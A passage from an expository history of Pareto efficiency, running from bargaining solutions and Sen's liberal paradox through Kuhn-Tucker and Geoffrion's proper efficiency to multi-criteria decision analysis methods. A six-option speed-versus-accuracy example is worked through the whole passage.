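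Suppose that policy A becomes unavailable. Nobody would have chosen it under either rule, but it was the best policy for Bob, so his maximum falls from 9 to 7. No remaining policy gives both people the same fraction of their maximum. If we choose the policy whose smaller fraction is largest, the choice moves from C, with 5/9, to D, with 4/7. Nash's independence condition rules out this kind of change. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, notes that among rules that meet the shared conditions, only Nash's is independent and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's is monotonic, so no such rule can be both.

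Six separate points do not form a convex set, so neither theorem applies to the table alone. If Ann and Bob can also use lotteries, C is no longer efficient, because a coin toss between B and D gives Ann 6 and Bob 5.5 on average. Nash's formula then selects a lottery with a one-third chance of B and a two-thirds chance of D, worth about 6.7 to Ann and 5 to Bob. The proportional rule selects a four-sevenths chance of B and a three-sevenths chance of D, worth about 5.7 to each. Choosing between the rules still means choosing how well Ann should do compared with Bob, but people can use the axioms to argue about that choice in general terms before they know which rule would favour them.

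### Sen's liberal paradox

All these approaches kept some form of the Pareto principle, and Arrow thought it was hardly open to debate. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen showed that the principle can conflict with even very limited individual rights.

In a version of Sen's example, there is one copy of a scandalous novel. Either Ann reads it, or Bob does, or nobody does. Ann is a prude and would most like nobody to read it, but she would rather read it herself than let it corrupt Bob. Bob would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy Ann's discomfort at reading it even more.

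| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | nobody reads it | Ann reads it | Bob reads it |
| Bob | Ann reads it | Bob reads it | nobody reads it |

A liberal would say that Ann should decide whether she reads the book, and Bob whether he does. Ann would rather nobody read it than read it herself, so nobody reading it is better than Ann reading it. Bob would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Bob reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both of them prefer Ann reading it to Bob reading it, so by the Pareto principle Ann reading it is better than Bob reading it. The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society chooses, another is better.

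Sen's theorem generalises this by showing that no rule can accept every set of preferences, respect the Pareto principle, let at least two people each decide between at least one pair of options, and always avoid cycles in the social preference. The theorem doesn't use Arrow's independence condition or require a complete ordering, so the usual ways out of Arrow's theorem don't work here.

The example also shows that respecting rights can lead to inefficiency. If each person decides for themselves whether to read the novel, Bob reads it and Ann does not, although both would prefer the reverse.

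Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham replied to Sen in 1971, at the start of a long debate that *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* traces up to 1996. Sen observed in his answer, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), that they were disputing his definition of liberalism, not the validity of his theorem. Robert Nozick made the most influential criticism of that definition in 1974. He argued that a right is not a power to rank states of society. When Ann exercises her right not to read the book, she removes some outcomes, and society can then choose among the rest. This avoids the circle, but both Ann and Bob may still want to change the result.

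Others suggested that Ann and Bob should change the outcome by agreement. Ann could promise to read the book if Bob promises not to, and both would be better off. Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people waive a right when using it would leave them worse off. Ann's refusal to read the book leads to Bob reading it, her worst outcome, so she would waive her right. Sen doubted that an agreement would solve the problem. Ann would still have a reason to skip the book, and Bob to read it secretly, so someone would have to check what they do in private to enforce the bargain. He also thought that a person who takes liberty seriously might not want to make such a bargain, even if they preferred its outcome.

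A third response is to give less weight to meddlesome preferences. Both people prefer Ann to read the book mainly because of what each wants for the other. If we count only Ann's wishes about her own reading and Bob's about his, they no longer agree that Ann should be the reader, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply. Arrow had already noted the intuition that a person's preferences about matters that are "none of his business" should not count, but he added that deciding which matters those are is itself a value judgement. Formally, someone's dislike of factory smoke on their land is no different from their dislike of another country's religion.

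*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* derives a similar conflict from the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and questions whether restricting people's preferences would easily resolve it.

The reply about meddlesome preferences best explains the conflict. Pareto's test is persuasive when everyone gains in their own life, as with bread and wine, but less so when people agree because of their views on how somebody else should live. The test as usually stated does not distinguish between these cases, because it uses only the order of people's preferences and not the reasons for them.

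### Best options and maximal options

Sen also questioned the assumption that a principle must pick out one best option. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) distinguishes optimal from maximal options. An option is *optimal*, or best, if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other option is better. The two coincide when the ranking is complete and has no cycles, but can differ when it leaves pairs unranked. Under Pareto's ranking, policies A to E are all maximal, but none is best because none is at least as good as the other four.

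To show that careful reasoning can leave two options unranked, Sen imagines a man, Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking it through as fully as he can, Ashraf may conclude that neither rescue is better and that they are not equally good. He has still answered every question about how the two compare. He may also be sure that either rescue is better than doing nothing, so he has good reason to carry out one of them, even though he has no reason to call either best.

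Sen calls this *assertive* incompleteness, and contrasts it with *tentative* incompleteness, which more information or thought might remove. But people often have to act before the incompleteness is resolved. In the old story, Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better, although either was a reasonable choice and better than starving.

This is a plausible defence of acting on an incomplete ranking, and it fits Pareto's test well. A government that cannot rank B against D can still rule out F and choose one of the others. But choosing any maximal option can go wrong when choices come one after another. Suppose the government replaces policy B with A, and some years later replaces A with F. Dominance ranks neither pair, so each time the new policy is maximal among the two on offer. Yet both Ann and Bob are now worse off than under B. To avoid this,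 the government has to remember the options it has already given up.

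## From economics to mathematics: optimising several functions at once, 1951 to 1974

While Arrow and Nash were studying how to combine people's preferences, other researchers began to use dominance to compare quantities of goods, and soon the values of any mathematical functions. These problems did not require weighing Ann's satisfaction against Bob's, but somebody still had to choose among the efficient options. A common way was to give each criterion a weight and add up the weighted scores. Over the next two decades, mathematicians worked out which efficient options this method can find.

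### Koopmans and production without a market

Tjalling Koopmans, a Dutch-born economist at the Cowles Commission in Chicago, was interested in decisions that no market guides. In *Efficient Allocation of Resources*, Koopmans (1951) gave the example of a railway that must decide where to send its empty wagons. No market puts a price on having a wagon in one town rather than another, so the railway has to work out the routes itself. Planners in the US Air Force had a similar problem with thousands of goods and services, and hoped to solve it with the new electronic computers.

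Koopmans asked only how to produce goods, not who should receive them. In his model an *activity* turns some goods into others in fixed proportions, and a manager can run it at any scale. Outputs count as positive amounts and inputs as negative ones. A plan is *efficient* if no other attainable plan has at least as large an amount of every good and a larger amount of at least one. The comparison is dominance, with goods in place of people. Read literally, the definition makes an idle workshop efficient, because every other plan uses more labour. Koopmans's results about prices hold if we compare only final goods, the ones that people outside the workshop want.

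Suppose a workshop has 12 hours of labour and 12 hours of machine time a day. A table takes two hours of labour and one of machine time, and a chair takes one hour of labour and two of machine time. Making five tables and two chairs uses all the labour and nine hours of machine time. This plan is efficient because the workshop can't make more of either product without making less of the other.

Koopmans proved that every efficient plan has a set of *efficiency prices*. At these prices, every final good has a positive price, any input that is not fully used is free, no activity makes a profit, and every activity in use breaks even. In the workshop, machine time is free because three hours are left over. If an hour of labour costs 1, a table must cost 2 and a chair 1. These prices follow from the technology and the efficiency of the plan, so they exist even if nobody buys or sells anything.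 Koopmans also proved the converse, that any attainable plan with such prices is efficient.

At these prices the workshop's output is worth 2×5 + 1×2 = 12. No other plan is worth more, because every unit of value takes an hour of labour. The manager can also use the prices to decide which outside offers to accept. If a neighbour would swap three chairs for a table, the workshop could make six tables, swap one, and end up with five tables and three chairs. If the neighbour offered only two chairs, the workshop would gain nothing from the swap.

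Other efficient plans can have other prices. Making four tables and four chairs uses up both inputs, and a table can then be worth anything from half a chair to two chairs. Koopmans suggested that a central authority could steer production by setting the prices of final goods and telling managers to expand profitable activities and contract loss-making ones. He claimed that these rules would keep an efficient plan efficient, but not that they would lead to one. He noted that a market could set the prices of final goods instead, but they would then reflect consumers' preferences "weighted by the income distribution", and so depend on distribution, which he had set aside.

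### The vector maximum problem

At a conference in Berkeley in 1950, the Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker presented work he had done with Harold Kuhn, who had just finished his doctorate. Kjeldsen (2000) explains in *A Contextualized Historical Analysis of the Kuhn–Tucker Theorem in Nonlinear Programming* that they had set out to extend a theorem about linear programming, in which the goal and all the limits are linear formulas. Their paper became famous for its conditions for maximising one function subject to inequalities. William Karush had already proved these conditions in an unpublished master's thesis of 1939.

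A shorter part of *Nonlinear Programming* deals with optimising several functions at once. There, Kuhn and Tucker defined the *vector maximum problem*, which is to find a feasible x that no other feasible option dominates. They took the idea from Koopmans but extended it from outputs of goods to any functions with well-defined slopes, such as the strength and lightness of a bridge. According to Ehrgott, this seems to be the earliest mention in mathematics of optimising several functions.

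To solve the problem, Kuhn and Tucker multiplied each function by a positive constant and maximised the total,

w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₚfₚ(x).

They interpreted the constants as prices for several desired commodities. If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1, one unit of the first criterion is worth two units of the second.

An option with the largest weighted sum is always efficient if every weight is positive. Suppose x has the largest sum and some feasible y dominates it. Then each term wᵢfᵢ(y) is at least as large as wᵢfᵢ(x), and at least one is larger, so y has a larger sum than x, which contradicts the assumption. *The Structure of Admissible Points with Respect to Cone Dominance* (Bitran and Magnanti, 1977) points out that this result does not depend on convexity. It therefore holds for a list of six programs as well as for a workshop that can make fractions of a table.

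The weights have to be positive. If accuracy has a weight of zero, a program that scores (9, 0) ties with E, which scores (9, 1), so the method guarantees only a weakly efficient option.

### When weights can find every efficient option

The converse requires more. Suppose that the feasible options form a convex set, so that any mixture of two options is also feasible, and that every criterion is *concave*. This means that a mixture of two options scores at least as well as the same mixture of their scores, as happens when there are diminishing returns. Then every efficient option has the largest weighted sum for some set of weights, none of them negative and not all of them zero. The proof uses the same geometry as the second welfare theorem:

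1. Let x be efficient. Consider every list of scores that some feasible option can match or beat on all criteria. Because the criteria are concave, these lists form a convex set.
2. Now consider every list that is better than x's scores on all criteria. These lists also form a convex set. The two sets do not overlap, because x is efficient.
3. A straight line (or a plane) therefore separates them. It passes through x's scores, and its slope gives the weights. Every feasible option lies on or below it, so none has a larger weighted sum than x.
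4. No weight is negative. The lists in step 2 include arbitrarily high scores on each criterion, and a negative weight would put some of them on the wrong side of the line.

A developer cannot release a mixture of two programs, so this theorem does not cover the six versions A to F. Suppose the developer gives speed a weight of w and accuracy a weight of 1 − w. The winner changes as w rises:

| Weight on speed | Largest weighted sum |
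|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | A (1, 9) |
| From 0.4 to 3/7 (about 0.43) | B (4, 7) |
| From 3/7 to 0.75 | D (8, 4) |
| Above 0.75 | E (9, 1) |

Neighbouring versions tie at the boundaries. C, which scores (5, 5), is efficient but never has the highest weighted sum. Its sum is always 5. B's is 7 − 3w, which is more than 5 whenever w is below 2/3, and D's is 4 + 4w, which is more than 5 whenever w is above 1/4. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so B or D always has a higher sum than C.

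On a graph, C lies in a dent in the front. The point halfway between B and D is (6, 5.5), which is better than C on both criteria. No program has those scores, so nothing dominates C. But the weighted sum at the halfway point is the average of B's and D's, so B or D must score at least as well as the halfway point, and therefore better than C.

An efficient option that no weighted sum selects is called *unsupported*, but it can still be a good choice. Maximising the smaller of the two scores selects C, as it did for the six policies. Decision analysts later developed other methods that can select such options.

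A supported option can also be easy to miss. B comes out best only in a narrow range of weights, so a developer who tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on would find it only in a tie with A at 0.4. If B scored 6.8 for accuracy instead of 7, no weights would select it, although it would still be efficient.

*Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) separates supported options that are corners of the front from those between corners. A program that scored (6, 5.5) would lie between B and D. It would tie with both at a weight of 3/7 and lose at every other weight. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) shows that at least one corner wins for every set of weights, so trying more weights will never find an unsupported option.

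This limitation matters most when options are combinations of separate decisions, such as which projects to fund. Twenty yes-or-no decisions allow about a million combinations. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that the number of unsupported options may grow exponentially with the size of such a problem. Researchers define "supported" in several ways, but according to *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026), the definitions all agree for combinatorial problems with two criteria.

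### Kuhn and Tucker's anomaly

Even for concave functions, there is a gap between the two theorems. Positive weights always lead to an efficient option, but some efficient options may need a weight of zero. Kuhn and Tucker gave a simple example, which they credited to C. B. Tompkins. The aim is to maximise both

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = 2x − x²

for x of at least 0. Below x = 1 both functions rise with x, so none of those values is efficient. From x = 1 onwards f₁ keeps rising but f₂ falls, so every value from 1 upwards is efficient.

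At x = 1 both functions equal 1. If we increase x by a small amount t, f₁ rises by t and f₂ falls by t². When t is 0.1, the gain is ten times the loss, and when t is 0.01, it is a hundred times the loss. The ratio grows without limit as t shrinks towards zero.

No positive weights select x = 1, because the weighted sum w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ is largest at x = 1 + w₁/(2w₂), which equals 1 only when w₁ is zero. Equal weights give x = 1.5, and weights of w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 50 give x = 1.01.

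Kuhn and Tucker thought it would usually be natural to accept such a small loss for the gain, so they restricted their theory to what they called *proper* solutions. They replaced each function near x with a straight-line approximation of the same slope. A solution is proper if no feasible direction improves one approximation without making another worse. At x = 1 the slope of f₁ is 1 and the slope of f₂ is 0, so moving right improves the first approximation without changing the second, and the solution is improper. They proved that, for concave functions and under a technical condition on the constraints, the proper solutions are exactly those that some set of positive weights selects.

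They gave only one example of an improper solution with this defect. Allen Klinger showed in *Improper Solutions of the Vector Maximum Problem* (1967) that all the solutions they had excluded have it. But Arthur Geoffrion pointed out in the same year that their test can miss other solutions with the same defect.

### Geoffrion's definition

Geoffrion was a management scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a consultant to the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force. He observed that most Air Force planning problems had more than one criterion, and that analysts often rewrote them to have only one. He preferred to keep the conflict between criteria visible so that people could combine mathematics with their own judgement.

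Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, considered the functions f₁(x) = x² and f₂(x) = −x³, again for x ≥ 0. Every value of x is efficient, because f₁ rises and f₂ falls throughout. At x = 0 both slopes are zero, so no direction offers a gain under Kuhn and Tucker's test, and the solution counts as proper. But a step of t from 0 raises f₁ by t² and lowers f₂ by t³. A step of 0.1, for example, gains 0.01 and loses 0.001. The ratio of gain to loss is 1/t, which again grows without limit as t shrinks.

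Geoffrion therefore put a limit on the ratio itself. An efficient option x is *properly efficient* if there is a number M such that, whenever a feasible option y is better than x on some criterion i, it is worse on some criterion j and

[fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x)] / [fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(y)] ≤ M.

The top of the fraction is what y gains on criterion i, and the bottom is what it loses on criterion j. The same M has to work for every alternative y. In Kuhn and Tucker's example, no M works at x = 1, but M = 1 works at x = 1.5. From there, a step of t to the right gains t and loses t + t², and a step of t to the left gains t − t² and loses t.

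The condition rules out improvements that require almost no loss in other objectives in proportion to their size. *KKT conditions for optimization with generalized invex fuzzy functions* (2026) describes it the other way round, as ruling out improvements that require an unbounded loss, which is an easy mistake to make.

When there are finitely many options, every efficient option is properly efficient, because we can set M to the largest of finitely many ratios. For C, the largest ratio comes from switching to D, which gains three points of speed and loses one of accuracy, so M = 3 is enough. C is therefore properly efficient even though no weighted sum selects it.

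Geoffrion proved two theorems about weighted sums. The first is that if all the weights are positive, any option x with the largest weighted sum is properly efficient. With p criteria, M can be p − 1 times the largest ratio between two of the weights. Suppose that, compared with x, an option y gained on one criterion more than M times what it lost on each of the others. Even if y lost on all p − 1 of them, its weighted gain would be larger than its combined weighted losses, so it would have a larger weighted sum than x, which is impossible.

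The second theorem is that if the feasible set is convex and the criteria are concave, every properly efficient option x maximises some weighted sum of the criteria with positive weights. For each criterion i, the limit M rules out any option that gains on i relative to x and loses less than 1/M of that gain on every other criterion. A separating line then gives a weighted sum that x maximises, in which i has a weight of 1 and the other weights are not negative. Adding these sums gives a total that x also maximises, in which every criterion has a weight of at least 1.

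For concave problems, an analyst who tries every set of positive weights finds all the properly efficient options and no others. Geoffrion's definition, unlike Kuhn and Tucker's, does not require the functions to have a slope at every point, so it also applies to criteria with kinks or jumps.

Geoffrion thought an improperly efficient option "certainly seems undesirable" if the decision maker still wants more of the criterion that could gain. This is persuasive for someone willing to trade one criterion for another, but a regulator might want lower costs and still refuse any loss of safety. If f₂ measures safety, that regulator should choose x = 1. Proper efficiency therefore assumes that no criterion has absolute priority, an assumption that dominance alone does not make. It also does little to narrow the choice, because M can be as large as a million or a billion.

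Some problems have no properly efficient options. *Existence of efficient and properly efficient solutions* (2018) gives an example that amounts to maximising x² and −x for x of at least 0. Every value of x is efficient. Moving from x to a larger value y gains y² − x² on the first function and loses y − x on the second, so the ratio of gain to loss is y + x, which grows without limit as y increases. Weighted sums with positive weights have no maximum here either, because the total also grows without limit as x increases.

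This difficulty never arises in linear problems. Heinz Isermann proved in *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* (1974) that all their efficient solutions are properly efficient. The front in Koopmans's workshop consists of two straight edges. Making one more table means making two fewer chairs along one edge and half a chair fewer along the other, so no trade-off can become arbitrarily good.

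### How close improper options are to proper ones

Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell showed in 1953 that if a set of score lists is convex, bounded and includes its boundary, every efficient point either has the largest weighted sum for some positive weights or is a limit of points that do. In Kuhn and Tucker's example, weights of 1 and 50 give x = 1.01, and weights of 1 and 5,000 give x = 1.0001. An analyst can get as close to x = 1 as necessary without using a zero weight.

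Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024), in *ABB theorems*, sketch a proof that works by loosening the meaning of "better":

1. Let x be an efficient point. Count one point as better than another even if it is slightly worse on some criterion, provided that the loss is a small enough fraction of the gain elsewhere.
2. Fewer points survive this test. Choose a survivor that is either x itself or better than x in the looser sense.
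3. A separating line gives weights for this survivor, and none of them can be zero. If one were, a large gain on that criterion and a tiny loss on another would count as better but would lower the weighted sum.
4. Now make the permitted loss smaller and smaller. In the limit no point other than x is at least as good as x, so the survivors approach x.

Daniilidis and colleagues explain that, in economic terms, the theorem means every efficient allocation of goods lies close to one supported by positive prices. Geoffrion combined the theorem with his own results to conclude that, for continuous concave functions on a closed convex set, the scores of any improperly efficient option are a limit of the scores of properly efficient ones.

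The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many criteria, as in an economy that lasts forever and counts each year's output separately. In an example from Daniilidis and colleagues, all scores start at zero, and lowering the first score by a lets each of the others rise as high as √a. With a hundred criteria, all the others can rise to √a together, which gives an efficient point that positive weights can select. With infinitely many criteria, the example allows only lists of scores that tend to zero, so however much the first score is lowered, some other score is still below √a and could rise further. The starting point is then the only efficient point in its neighbourhood, and no positive weights select it.

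In *Topological properties of the efficient point set*, Peleg (1972) gave a new proof of the 1953 theorem and used the theorem to study the shape of the front. When the set of score lists is closed and convex, its efficient points form a *contractible* set, one that can shrink continuously to a single point. The front is therefore in one piece, and a decision maker could move gradually from any efficient outcome to any other without passing through an inefficient one. With the six programs, by contrast, the developer has to jump from one to the next.

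### How Pareto's name reached mathematics

The mathematicians used other words for what Little had called a Pareto "optimum" in 1950. Koopmans, Kuhn and Tucker wrote "efficient", while Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell wrote "admissible", a word also used in statistics. Ehrgott found no mention of Pareto in these works, although Arrow discussed him at length in his writing on economics.

Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley who later became known for fuzzy logic, brought the idea into control engineering under another name. Engineers usually chose a single measure of performance, found the system that did best on it, and called that system optimal. Zadeh warned against placing too much confidence in a system that is "optimal by definition" (quoted in Systems, Man & Cybernetics, 2015). His two-page paper *Optimality and non-scalar-valued performance criteria* (Zadeh, 1963) calls a system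 *noninferior* if no other system in its class is better. "Better" can refer to any partial order, so the definition does not require numerical scores.

The term "noninferiority" is still in use. MathWorks attributes it to Zadeh in the documentation for its engineering software MATLAB, and gives "Pareto optimality" as another name for it. Kuhn and Tucker had published theorems about the weighted-sum method twelve years before Zadeh's paper, although *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for choosing among efficient options, credits Zadeh's paper with introducing the method.

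The term "Pareto optimality" had reached optimisation by 1967, when Geoffrion's memorandum listed it with "admissibility" and "noninferiority" as other names for efficiency. The earliest articles in optimisation journals in which Ehrgott found "Pareto optimal" date from 1970, one by Giuseppe Basile and Thomas Vincent and the other by Vincent and George Leitmann. Both also used "undominated", which became "nondominated" in a 1974 article by Po-Lung Yu and Leitmann.

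In economics, by contrast, the term "Pareto-efficiency" has gradually replaced "Pareto-optimality" since the 1970s, according to Berthonnet and Delclite's (2015) study of the wording of 10,000 economics publications, *Pareto-Optimality or Pareto-Efficiency*. They think economists who use Pareto's test now present it more as a description of an outcome than as a judgement that the outcome is good.

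## Multi-criteria decision analysis: helping a person choose, 1955 to the present

A developer who knows that programs A to E are efficient still has to choose one to release. Multi-criteria decision analysis is meant to help with such choices. Its practitioners use mathematics to find efficient options, then rely on a *decision maker*, the person or body whose preferences settle the choice. In *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support*, Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988) wrote that none of the field's methods can produce a practical decision without people's involvement and approval.

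An analyst can ask for those preferences before, after or during the search for efficient options. *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (Miettinen, 1994) sorts the methods largely by this timing. Asking first saves computation, but the decision maker has to state preferences without knowing which options are possible. Asking afterwards avoids this, but the list of efficient options may be very long. Asking during the search lets the decision maker learn from each result, though it takes more of their time.

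The six programs show how much the choice of method matters:

| Version | Speed | Accuracy | Sum | Sum with accuracy doubled | Largest shortfall from (9, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 5 |
| E | 9 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| F | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 6 |

### Before the search: weights and priorities

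If the developer gives speed and accuracy equal weights, D wins with 12. If a colleague then marks accuracy out of 20 instead of 10, every accuracy score doubles and A wins with 19 under the same equal weights, though the programs haven't changed. To keep D first, the developer would have to halve the weight on accuracy. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns users of weighted averages about this dependence on scoring scales.

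A weight is therefore an exchange rate between units, and "accuracy matters as much as speed" does not determine one. Analysts often try to remove the units by dividing each criterion by its range, the gap between its best and worst scores among the efficient options. Miettinen gives a formula from Ralph Steuer, who multiplies criterion i by

Kᵢ = (1/Rᵢ) / (1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + … + 1/Rₙ),

where Rᵢ is the range. With accuracy out of 20, the ranges are 8 and 16, so speed gets a factor of 2/3 and accuracy 1/3. D then scores 8 and A about 6.7, and D wins again. But the ranges depend on which options are on the list. An unusually fast newcomer would widen the range for speed and so make each point of speed count for less, even if nobody wanted the newcomer.

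Some decision makers prefer to rank the criteria. In a *lexicographic* ordering, they compare options on the most important criterion and use the next one only to break ties. The result is always efficient. If speed comes first, the developer gets E, even though D is only one point slower and three points more accurate. Miettinen points out that less important criteria rarely have any influence.

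### Targets: goal programming

Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson introduced goal programming in 1955, and Charnes and Cooper named it in 1961. The decision maker sets a target for each criterion. The analyst measures how far each option misses each target, multiplies each miss by a weight, and picks the option with the smallest total. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, connect the method with the work of Herbert Simon, who argued that people seldom maximise, but instead form aspirations and turn their attention elsewhere once an outcome meets them.

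Suppose the developer wants a speed of 3 and an accuracy of 6, and counts only shortfalls. B and F both meet the targets, so they tie at zero. C falls short by 1, A and D by 2, and E by 5. A computer could then return F, although B dominates it. If the developer counts overshoots as well, F wins, because B is one point above each target.

Goal programming can return an inefficient option even when no option meets all the targets. In an example from Ogryczak and Lahoda, the aim is to minimise two criteria, and the efficient pairs of values lie on the line from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The targets are 0 and 3, and no option gets the first value below 1. Goal programming can return (1, 3), although (1, 2) has the same first value and a lower second one.

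Ogryczak and Lahoda repair the method by counting the amount by which an option beats a target as a negative shortfall. The analyst picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest, and breaks ties by the weighted total. With the targets (3, 6), B's largest shortfall is −1 and F's is 0, so B wins. The repaired method always gives an efficient option. If one option dominates another, none of its shortfalls is larger and at least one is smaller, so it has a smaller total and wins any tie.

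The original method also implies odd preferences. Once a program reaches the target speed of 3, making it three times as fast adds no value. Below the target, every missing point counts equally, although most people would mind the fifth missing point more than the first. Miettinen reports this criticism from Richard Rosenthal, who showed that goal programming amounts to maximising a value function made of straight pieces.

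### After the search: limits on all criteria but one

In 1971, Yacov Haimes, Leon Lasdon and David Wismer proposed maximising one criterion while setting a minimum level for each of the others. If the developer wants the fastest program with an accuracy of at least 5, the candidates are A, B, C and F. The fastest of these is C, which no weighted sum can select.

An analyst can list the whole front by changing the limit. Minimum accuracies of 9, 7, 5, 4 and 1 give A, B, C, D and E in turn. Miettinen proves that this works for any problem, convex or not. If the analyst uses an efficient option's own scores as the limits, no other option can meet them and do better on the remaining criterion, because it would then dominate the efficient option.

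The method can also return a program that is only weakly efficient, such as one with scores (9, 0), which would tie with E if the minimum accuracy were 0. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the most accurate of the tied programs. If there is no tie, the chosen program is always efficient.

A developer could also set the limit before the search, but this can hide a good trade-off. D misses the limit of 5 by one point but is three points faster than C, and the developer would learn this only by also seeing the results for neighbouring limits. A graph of the front is enough when there are two criteria, but the combinations of limits multiply when there are more. Miettinen notes that people find it hard to choose from a large set of solutions and that analysts have to work out how to display one.

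### During the search: the ideal point and reference points

The *ideal point* combines the best available score on every criterion. Here it is (9, 9), which no program reaches. The *Chebyshev method* picks the option whose largest shortfall from the ideal point is smallest. C falls short by 4 on both criteria, while every other program falls short by at least 5 on one of them, so the method picks C. Kalai and Smorodinsky's bargaining rule also uses each side's best possible result, but it gives both sides the same fraction of their best possible gains.

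With weights, the Chebyshev method can select any efficient option. To get B, whose shortfalls are 5 and 2, the developer can use weights of 1/5 and 1/2. Both of B's weighted shortfalls are then 1, and every other program has at least one that is larger. Using the reciprocal of each shortfall as its weight works in general, because an option with a smaller largest weighted shortfall would have to be better than the chosen one on every criterion. A and E each have a shortfall of zero, so for them the analyst first moves the ideal point slightly outwards. The method still depends on units. If accuracy is scored out of 20, the ideal point is (9, 18), and the unweighted rule picks B instead of C.

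Around 1980 Andrzej Wierzbicki, a Polish systems scientist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, replaced the ideal point with a *reference point* that the decision maker chooses and can keep changing. If the reference point is a = (a₁, …, aₙ), the computer picks the option x that minimises

maxᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ − fᵢ(x)) + ε Σᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ − fᵢ(x)).

The λs are scaling factors, which the software usually calculates, and ε is a tiny positive number that breaks ties. The formula counts overshoots as negative shortfalls, so it returns an efficient option whether or not the reference point is achievable.

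Suppose both λs are 1 and the developer asks for (7, 7). The computer returns C, which falls short by 2 on each criterion. The developer finds a speed of 5 too low and asks for (8, 5), accepting less accuracy. The computer now returns D, which falls short by only 1 on accuracy. The developer can stop there or try another point. In a later extension, the decision maker gives both a required level and a desired level for each criterion.

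Lewandowski and Wierzbicki defend interaction by arguing that people do not come to a computer with fixed preferences, but learn as they use it. They also cite research suggesting that experts decide by intuition and, unlike novices, seldom break a problem into parts. They therefore see the computer mainly as a way to learn about an unfamiliar problem, and less as a way to find one best answer.

The solution people choose may also depend on how they search for it. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reports that Buchanan and Corner tested this in 1997 on a production scheduling problem. In one interactive method, developed by Stanley Zionts and Jyrki Wallenius, people began at a given solution and repeatedly chose a direction of improvement. The starting point significantly affected the solution they reached. Buchanan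 and Corner found no such effect when people could explore the solutions freely. Reaching an efficient solution in an interactive session therefore doesn't prove that the person has found the option they would like best.

### Value functions and when scores can be added

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa took a different approach in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. They tried to capture a person's preferences in a formula that could rank any options, including ones that nobody had yet thought of. The simplest version is an *additive value function*,

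V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ),

where vᵢ turns the score on criterion i into a value from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The weight wᵢ is then the value of moving criterion i from its worst level to its best.

This is more flexible than a weighted sum of the raw scores, because vᵢ can be a curve. If the developer cares much more about avoiding very low scores than reaching very high ones, each score s might have a value of −1/s³ (before rescaling to run from 0 to 1). The total is then about −0.016 for C, −0.018 for D and −0.019 for B. So an additive value function can select C, although no weighted sum of the raw scores does.

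Adding values makes sense only if the criteria are *preferentially independent*, meaning the trade-offs a person would accept between some criteria do not depend on the levels of the others. Someone who likes red wine with beef and white wine with fish cannot score the wine and the food separately and add the scores. Given some technical conditions, independence for every group of criteria is enough for an additive formula when there are three or more criteria, but two criteria require a further condition.

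Sun and colleagues checked independence in an experiment on renting a flat, where the criteria were monthly rent, distance to work and distance to a shopping centre. A participant adjusted the rent of one flat until it was as attractive as a more expensive flat closer to work, with both flats far from the shops. The researchers then changed both flats to be close to the shops and asked whether they were still equally attractive. If so, the trade-off between rent and distance to work did not depend on the distance to the shops.

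Choices that involve risk require a stronger condition. Consider a coin toss between a program that scores (9, 9) and one that scores (1, 1), and another toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9). In both, each criterion has an even chance of being 9 or 1, so an additive formula must rate the two tosses equally. A developer who dreads a program that is both slow and inaccurate will prefer the toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9). Keeney and Raiffa's more general formula for two criteria allows for this by adding a product term:

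U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ again run from 0 to 1. If both ks are 0.6, the toss between (9, 9) and (1, 1) is worth 0.5 and the other is worth 0.6. The formula applies if the person's attitude to gambles on one criterion does not depend on the level of the other.

A complete formula would settle the choice but is hard to obtain. Miettinen cites 1984 experiments by Richard de Neufville and Mark McCord, in which methods that should have produced the same function gave results that differed by more than 50 per cent. Checking whether similar questions get consistent answers does not solve this, because a biased method can produce consistent answers.

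### Roy's outranking methods

In an additive formula, a large enough gain on one criterion can make up for almost any loss on another. Bernard Roy, a French mathematician, doubted that people always want this, or that they can always compare two options. In 1968 he published ELECTRE, the first of the *outranking* methods. In its basic form, x outranks y if it passes two tests:

- The criteria on which x is at least as good as y carry enough of the total weight.
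- On no criterion is x worse than y by more than a set amount, the *veto threshold*.

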